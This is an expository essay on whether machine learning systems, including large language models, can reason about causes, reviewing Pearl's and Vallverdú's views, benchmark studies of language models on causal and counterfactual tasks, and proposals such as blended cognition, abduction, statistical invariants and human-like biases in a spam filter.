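Large language models such as ChatGPT are neural networks that learn to continue text. Tiehen (2026) applies Pearl's argument to them in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. One of his examples comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had held prayers for it within the past month. This is probably because people prayed during droughts, and droughts there tended to end in rain. The correlation alone doesn't show this, so a learner must start with some causal assumptions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "No Causes in, No Causes out". Tiehen argues that standard language models start with no causal assumptions and therefore can't understand causation.

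Tiehen mostly assumes this premise to see what follows from it. He concludes that language models don't understand other minds, since that requires a causal theory of beliefs and desires, and that they can't really assert or promise anything. He regards the plausibility of these consequences as an indirect defence of Pearl. The defence is weak, because someone who thinks that language models understand causes will find the consequences implausible.

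The premise is doubtful for language models. A table of prayers and rainfall contains no causal explanations, but the text these models learn from is full of them, in reports of experiments, medical textbooks and accounts of why the prayers in Murcia preceded rain. People supplied these explanations, which in a way supports Vallverdú's point that deep learning is never just data, although he was thinking of the people who run the systems, not those who wrote the training text.

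A sceptic can answer that the models only repeat causal statements from their training data. Some researchers call them "causal parrots" for this reason. To test this, researchers can give the models problems whose answers can't be in that data.

### Tests of language models

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 48 people from an earlier experiment. Each problem described two independent causes of one effect. In one version, urbanisation and low interest in religion both cause high social mobility. The people and the models judged, from 0 to 100, how likely one of the three was, given information about the others. The eleven questions were set in stories about weather, economics and society.

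The most telling pattern is "explaining away". If mobility is high and one learns that the society is urbanised, low interest in religion becomes less likely, because urbanisation already explains the mobility. Someone who only associated the three would tend to think low interest in religion more likely.

| | Correlation with people's answers | Correlation with best-fitting causal model | Explaining away |
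|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.78 | Weak |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.89 | Stronger than in people |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.88 | Strongest |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | Absent; the reverse pattern |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.67 | Absent; the reverse pattern |

So the two better models reasoned more like the causal ideal than people did. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than twenty models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* and found that most explained away more strongly than people. They also replaced the variable names with random strings, which makes it harder to attribute the results to memory. But people allowed more for causes that the story did not mention, while the models mostly stuck to the stated ones, which is a weakness wherever there may be hidden confounders.

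In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) tested language models on puzzles about causation from philosophy. Suppose mains electricity lights a lamp and also keeps a backup generator switched off. If the mains had failed, the lamp would still have been lit, yet the mains is what lit it. Such cases show that a simple counterfactual test does not always find the cause, which lends some support to Vallverdú's caution. GPT-4 named the causes correctly in 13 of 25 puzzles, and GPT-3.5 did so in one. On a slightly different version of the task, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 fully right and 2 wrong, DeepSeek-R1 got 10 fully right and none wrong, and o3-mini got 2 fully right and 12 wrong. The remaining answers were partly right. Vervoort and Nikolaev graded the answers against their own definition of cause, and they stress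 that the test is small.

In all these tests the question stated the causal structure, so they measure reasoning from a causal model and not the ability to discover one. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is more demanding. It gives a language model a story that describes the causes, a table of invented data and a question from any of Pearl's three levels. Some questions have no answer, and the model must say so. On the questions with a single right answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% and GPT-5.5 81.0%. The task closely matches the one Pearl designed his program for, which also had to report when it could not answer. The main difference is that the language model must work out the assumptions from ordinary prose. Pearl's remark in 2018 that no learning machine could answer a new question about interventions is out of date.

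*The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports less favorable results on open-ended counterfactual questions. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. Models did better on scientific and technical questions, where the mechanisms are more stable. This fits Vallverdú's remark that counterfactuals drift into fiction without well-established rules.

High scores on such tests don't necessarily show causal reasoning, though. On another set of counterfactual questions, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs (2026)* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got about half right when asked for one-word answers, no better than guessing. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, got 79.1%, presumably by picking up patterns in how the questions were made.

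The remaining ability is to find causes without being told them. A language model that can run experiments is not limited to associations here, since Pearl himself says that children and AI planners learn about interventions by acting. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) put 13 models in simulated worlds where the variables had meaningless names. The models had to find the direct causes of an outcome using limited observations and experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds when it received the results of experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, but in only 9 when the experiments left the other variables free to change.

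Without guidance, the models rarely ran the better kind of experiment. Liu and colleagues trace 94.5% of the errors to poor experiments rather than poor reasoning from the results. A budget 125 times as large raised the success rate from 17% to 78%, but even then the models held the other variables fixed in only 15% of attempts. Three models that had never done this started to when given a five-step procedure, but they still did worse than stronger models.

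## Combining several ways of reasoning, and what reliable AI needs

The language models in the simulated worlds often reasoned well from good experiments but seldom chose to run them. Vallverdú's broader proposal for AI is that machines should combine many ways of reasoning, as people do, and its central problem is also how to choose among methods. In *Blended Cognition*, Vallverdú and Müller (2019) give the example of a researcher with a headache who goes to buy coffee. She feels for coins while reading the machine's codes, knows from the smell that the coffee is ready, and passes the hot cup from hand to hand. Then a friend phones with a serious problem, so she looks for somewhere to put the cup down and works out how to help. She does some of this automatically and some deliberately, and no single method covers all of it.

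Vallverdú and Müller call this mixing of methods "blended cognition" and want engineers to build "multi-heuristic procedures" into robots and AI. They list 21 things that people combine, including deduction, analogy, imitation, moral codes, and both Bayesian and frequentist statistics, the two rival approaches in Vallverdú's early work. When time is short, a quick rule can work better than an exact calculation. But the coffee example mostly shows one person doing several different things. Causal questions are harder because several methods may give different answers to the same question.

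### Abduction

Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In *What the #®¥§≠$@ is Creativity?*, Sans Pinillos and Vallverdú (2021) regard abduction as the operational basis of human reasoning. It generates possible explanations and then narrows them down. Unlike a valid deduction, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so its results are tentative.

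Sans Pinillos and Vallverdú take their example from a Star Wars film. A Jedi knight cannot find a planet on the archive's map, although gravity is pulling the nearby stars towards the empty spot where it should be. A child suggests that someone erased the planet from the archive. The knight had not thought of this because only another Jedi could have done it, and he trusted the other Jedi. Sans Pinillos and Vallverdú call such a limiting assumption a constraint, and whatever overturns it a trigger.

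Fisher reasoned abductively when he proposed that a genotype might cause both smoking and lung cancer. A network trained only to predict cancer from smoking records would not have produced that hypothesis, because the records did not include the gene. Abduction can therefore supply hypotheses about unrecorded causes, which curve fitting lacks. But narrowing down the explanations can take further evidence, as with the two invented smoking models. Vallverdú expects computational abduction to find new causal relationships in large datasets. It could suggest some, but researchers would then have to test them.

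### Statistical invariants

Vallverdú sees something close to abduction in the work of Vladimir Vapnik, whom he later thanked for advice on the subject. Vapnik and Izmailov (2019), in *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory*, want a program to learn a function f(x), the probability that a case x is positive. Besides making the prediction errors small, the function must agree with the data on chosen properties of the cases. For each property ψ, which they call a predicate, it must satisfy

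(1/n) Σ ψ(x_i) f(x_i) = (1/n) Σ ψ(x_i) y_i

Here n is the number of cases, and y_i is 1 if case i is positive and 0 otherwise. Such an equation is a statistical invariant.

In the simplest case, ψ equals 1 for everyone, and the average prediction must equal the observed share of positives. The invented smoking records contain 550 cancers among 10,000 people, so the average prediction must be 5.5%. A program could meet this condition by predicting 5.5% for everybody, or 10% for smokers and 1% for non-smokers. A second predicate equals 1 for smokers and 0 for others, so the predictions for the 5,000 smokers must add up to 410, an average of 8.2%. Together, the two conditions require an average of 2.8% for non-smokers. Each condition rules out some wrong functions, so a program may need fewer examples to find a good one.

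Vallverdú compares this to the "duck test", in which something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. If the predicate is quacking, the predicted share of ducks among things that quack must match the observed share. He also values Vapnik's use of "privileged information", which a program has during training but not afterwards. A doctor's comments on old scans would be an example.

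Statistical invariants do not show which variable is the cause and which is the effect. They come from the table of smokers and cancers, which is the same in both smoking models. They also apply equally well to a program that predicts smoking from cancer. Its predictions would have to average 50% overall and 74.5% for people with cancer, and nothing in the equations would show that the direction was wrong. Statistical invariants also differ from the invariance across environments that Bottou connects with causation, because Vapnik's equations describe a single set of data. A researcher can use causal knowledge to choose good predicates, but has to get that knowledge from another source.

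### Neural networks with symbolic programs

Another component joins neural networks to programs that follow explicit rules. Vallverdú's example is the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which researchers at MIT, IBM and DeepMind built to answer questions about pictures. When asked how many red cubes a picture shows, it uses neural networks to pick out the objects and to turn the question into a short program that selects and counts the red cubes. People can read the program to see how the system reached its answer.

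This makes the reasoning clearer but not causal, since counting cubes does not involve predicting what would happen if someone moved one. The rules could instead include a causal graph, but then the system's causal knowledge would be only as good as the graph. Hand-written rules can also fail in unexpected situations. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (Veloz, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has a rule to stop at red lights and may not cope when an emergency vehicle needs the road.

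### Human biases in a spam filter

Vallverdú suggests that deep learning should adopt some human cognitive biases. He wonders whether human creativity comes from these biases. Sans Pinillos and Vallverdú call them vital for survival, because people often have to act before they have all the facts. Vallverdú hopes that biases will let machines learn from small samples, much as Student's t-test let statisticians do so.

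His main evidence comes from *A machine learning model with human cognitive biases* (2018), in which Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa tested a spam filter with two such biases built in. The symmetric bias leads people to infer "if the ground is wet, it rained" from "if it rained, the ground is wet". The mutually exclusive bias leads people who are told "if you don't clean your room, you can't play" to infer that they can play if they do clean it. Neither inference is logically valid, though both are often useful.

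The starting point was naive Bayes, a simple method that estimates how likely each word is in spam and in legitimate email, then multiplies the probabilities for all the words in a message. Let a be the share of spam that contains a given word and b the share that does not, and let c and d be the same shares for legitimate email. Naive Bayes uses a as the word's probability in spam. Taniguchi and colleagues replaced it with

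[a + bd/(b + d)] / [a + b + ac/(a + c) + bd/(b + d)]

Without the added fractions, this equals a, since a and b add up to 1. The fractions bring in both biases to a degree that depends on the data.

Suppose "casino" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate email. In plain naive Bayes, the word is 20 times as likely in spam. The new formula gives 0.44 for spam and 0.31 for legitimate email, a ratio of only 1.4. The added fractions are the same for both classes, so the formula always brings the ratio closer to 1. This is sensible when data are scarce, because a word may be missing from forty legitimate emails by chance. But statisticians already do this with smoothing methods that are not based on human psychology.

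Taniguchi and colleagues used two public collections of email, one with 3,900 legitimate messages and 1,897 spam, the other with 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. They trained the filters on between 48 and 1,440 messages, with various proportions of spam, and kept half of each collection for testing. They tested the filter with the new formula and an enhanced version that also used each word's share of all the words in each class. They compared both with naive Bayes, support vector machines, logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network.

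The enhanced version did best overall on the F-measure, a score that combines how much spam a filter catches with how often it is right when it calls something spam. It also handled unbalanced data better than the other methods. When the training set had only 25 spam messages and the number of legitimate ones grew, support vector machines, logistic regression, random forests and the neural network all got worse at recognising spam. So did the biased filter without the enhancement, though Taniguchi and colleagues could not say exactly why.

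This supports human biases less than it seems to. The winning filter needed the extra information about word shares, which does not come from human psychology. Plain naive Bayes scored lower but also coped with the unbalanced data, probably in part because Taniguchi and colleagues set all the filters of this family to treat spam and legitimate email as equally likely beforehand, regardless of the training set. The neural network had just ten units in its hidden layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep learning. A later study, *Self-incremental learning vector quantization with human cognitive biases*, built the same two biases into another learning method. They improved its results, but seemed to suit data with attributes that people understand, such as measurements of flowers, better than waveform data such as sonar.

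Another, more basic problem for Vallverdú is that the symmetric bias ignores direction. This is fine for a spam filter, which needs only correlations, since it does not matter whether the word "casino" makes a message spam. Causal reasoning, however, depends on direction. Rain wets the ground, but the ground may be wet because of a sprinkler, as Taniguchi and colleagues themselves point out. Inferring rain from wet ground is a reasonable abduction if one then checks for sprinklers, but a mistake otherwise.

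### Bias as a fault

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats cognitive bias in language models as a fault. It defines this bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where that answer can be computed. The researchers tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. In multiple-choice opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. When the models compared two items, changing the items' order changed their choice in 30% to 66% of cases.

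Instructions to avoid bias greatly reduced the preference for first options but made biases in judgement slightly worse. Huang and colleagues then altered the internal activity of Llama and Qwen directly, which cut biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama lost almost none of its other abilities, but suppressing Qwen's judgement biases lowered its scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points. Perhaps some of these shortcuts are linked to useful abilities, as Vallverdú might expect, or perhaps the method was too crude.

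Much of the disagreement is about whether "bias" means an error or a tendency to favour some conclusions before seeing much evidence. An error by definition cannot be a resource, but such a tendency may help with one task and hurt with another. How the bias gets into the machine also matters. Taniguchi and colleagues chose theirs, wrote it as a formula and could test whether it helped, whereas a network can pick up a bias from its data without anyone noticing.

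Such a bias can also grow when a network learns from people's judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers classified groups as more sad 65% of the time, while the same network trained on accurate labels was 96% accurate and showed no bias. Vallverdú accepts that developers must control biased data and malicious biases. His proposal therefore needs a test of each bias on the task it is used for, and the spam experiment does not provide one for causal tasks.

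### Slime mould and other living models

Vallverdú also looks for ways of reasoning in organisms much simpler than people. Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2017), in *Slime mould*, discuss *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei and no neurons that can grow to tens of centimetres. It connects food sources with a network of tubes, keeps the routes for moving nutrients short and avoids harmful substances. They argue that it has knowledge in a minimal sense, because it evaluates its surroundings rather than just reacting like a thermostat. For example, it will cross worse ground to reach richer food, and it goes dormant when food runs out.

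On their account, an organism has cognition only if part of it regulates the rest and is partly independent of its basic metabolism. This is a serious attempt to say where cognition begins, but it does not show that slime mould understands causes. A cell that moves towards a chemical usually found near food will do well whether the chemical comes from the food or just tends to occur in the same places. Slime mould can also solve problems in geometry and arithmetic, but only if someone first translates them into patterns of attractive and repellent substances.

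In 2020 Vallverdú gave another reason for turning to biology. He argued that formal systems have dead ends such as incompleteness, which Kurt Gödel established by proving that no consistent set of rules a computer could apply can prove every truth of arithmetic. But a computer simulating an organism still applies rules, and incompleteness doesn't explain why a network can't tell the two smoking models apart.

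Vallverdú (2022), in *Para-functional engineering*, contrasts machines, which adapt through mathematical algorithms, with humans, who adapt through subtler chemical and symbolic processes. Veloz draws a similar contrast for causal reasoning. Organisms continually rebuild themselves, and their goals come from the need to stay alive. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients is learning about its surroundings and maintaining itself in one process. A machine-learning system gets its goal, such as reducing prediction errors, from its designers, and its hardware stays the same whatever it learns. It may associate hospital beds with death without inferring that beds are where sick people receive treatment.

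Veloz's argument gives little support to copying biological heuristics into ordinary software. He thinks artificial systems would need materials that maintain themselves, and suggests experiments with simple cells and with hybrids of living and artificial parts. His objection would also apply to Vallverdú's work on simulating the brain chemistry of emotions.

It is also doubtful that causal knowledge requires self-maintenance. Doll and Hill's conclusion about smoking did not depend on whether they wanted to survive, save lives or earn a salary. Richens and Everitt's theorem likewise concerns how well an agent copes with change, not where its goals come from. Veloz also places machine learning on Pearl's lowest level, but that placement no longer fits language models that run experiments, even if they often run poor ones. Biology may still be a good source of ideas, as long as researchers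 test what each one adds.

### When heuristics conflict

Combining methods raises the question of which to trust when they disagree. Vallverdú and Müller don't want a rigid hierarchy of control. They say that engineers will need to define a "layer-managing system" to switch between heuristics, which leaves the hardest part of the design undone. For Sans Pinillos and Vallverdú, too, the fundamental question is "how we can choose". Their constraints and triggers describe how people's options narrow and widen, but a machine would also need a rule for choosing among those options.

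Pearl's levels suggest part of such a rule. Suppose the invented genotype model is true. A neural network predicts a cancer risk of 8.2% for a smoker, while a causal model implies that banning smoking would not change anyone's risk. An insurer who wants to know how many smokers will fall ill should use the first result, and a government considering a ban should use the second. Because the methods are used for different questions, they do not conflict, and none has to rank permanently above the others, which is what Vallverdú and Müller wanted. But if two causal models give different effects for a ban, the machine needs more evidence, or it should report that it cannot determine the effect.

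### Requirements for reliable use

Vallverdú leaves the final judgment to people. In the 2020 article, he says the results of deep learning should be explainable, because otherwise they would amount to "a new algorithmic form of magic thinking". He points to a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Explanations help people find mistakes, but an explanation of how a system reached a prediction may not explain why the predicted event happens.

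He also wants an "epistemic" algorithm that would take several other things into account:

- **Economy of causes.** Other things being equal, an explanation with fewer causes is better. This would favour the model in which smoking causes cancer, because it needs no hidden genotype. It would be the wrong choice if the genotype were real.
- **Confidence.** The system should state how sure it is. To be useful, the statement has to cover the choice of causal model as well as the precision of the figures.
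- **Risk.** Someone should assess what could go wrong if people relied on the result, as Hill did with cigarettes.
- **Coherence.** The result should fit the rest of scientific knowledge. This protects against absurd correlations, but it can also count against discoveries. Most doctors blamed cholera on bad air when Snow blamed the water.

How to balance these aims depends on the standards of the system's users, so Vallverdú wants people to supervise the process at specific checkpoints. He would let them check only at the end if they are looking for more extreme results, though he says such results may be mistaken.

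Checking the answer to a causal question at the end is often too late. A reviewer who sees only the final percentages for smokers and non-smokers cannot correct for a genotype that nobody recorded. The most valuable time to check is before training, when researchers decide what to measure and can still ask what else might cause both smoking and cancer.
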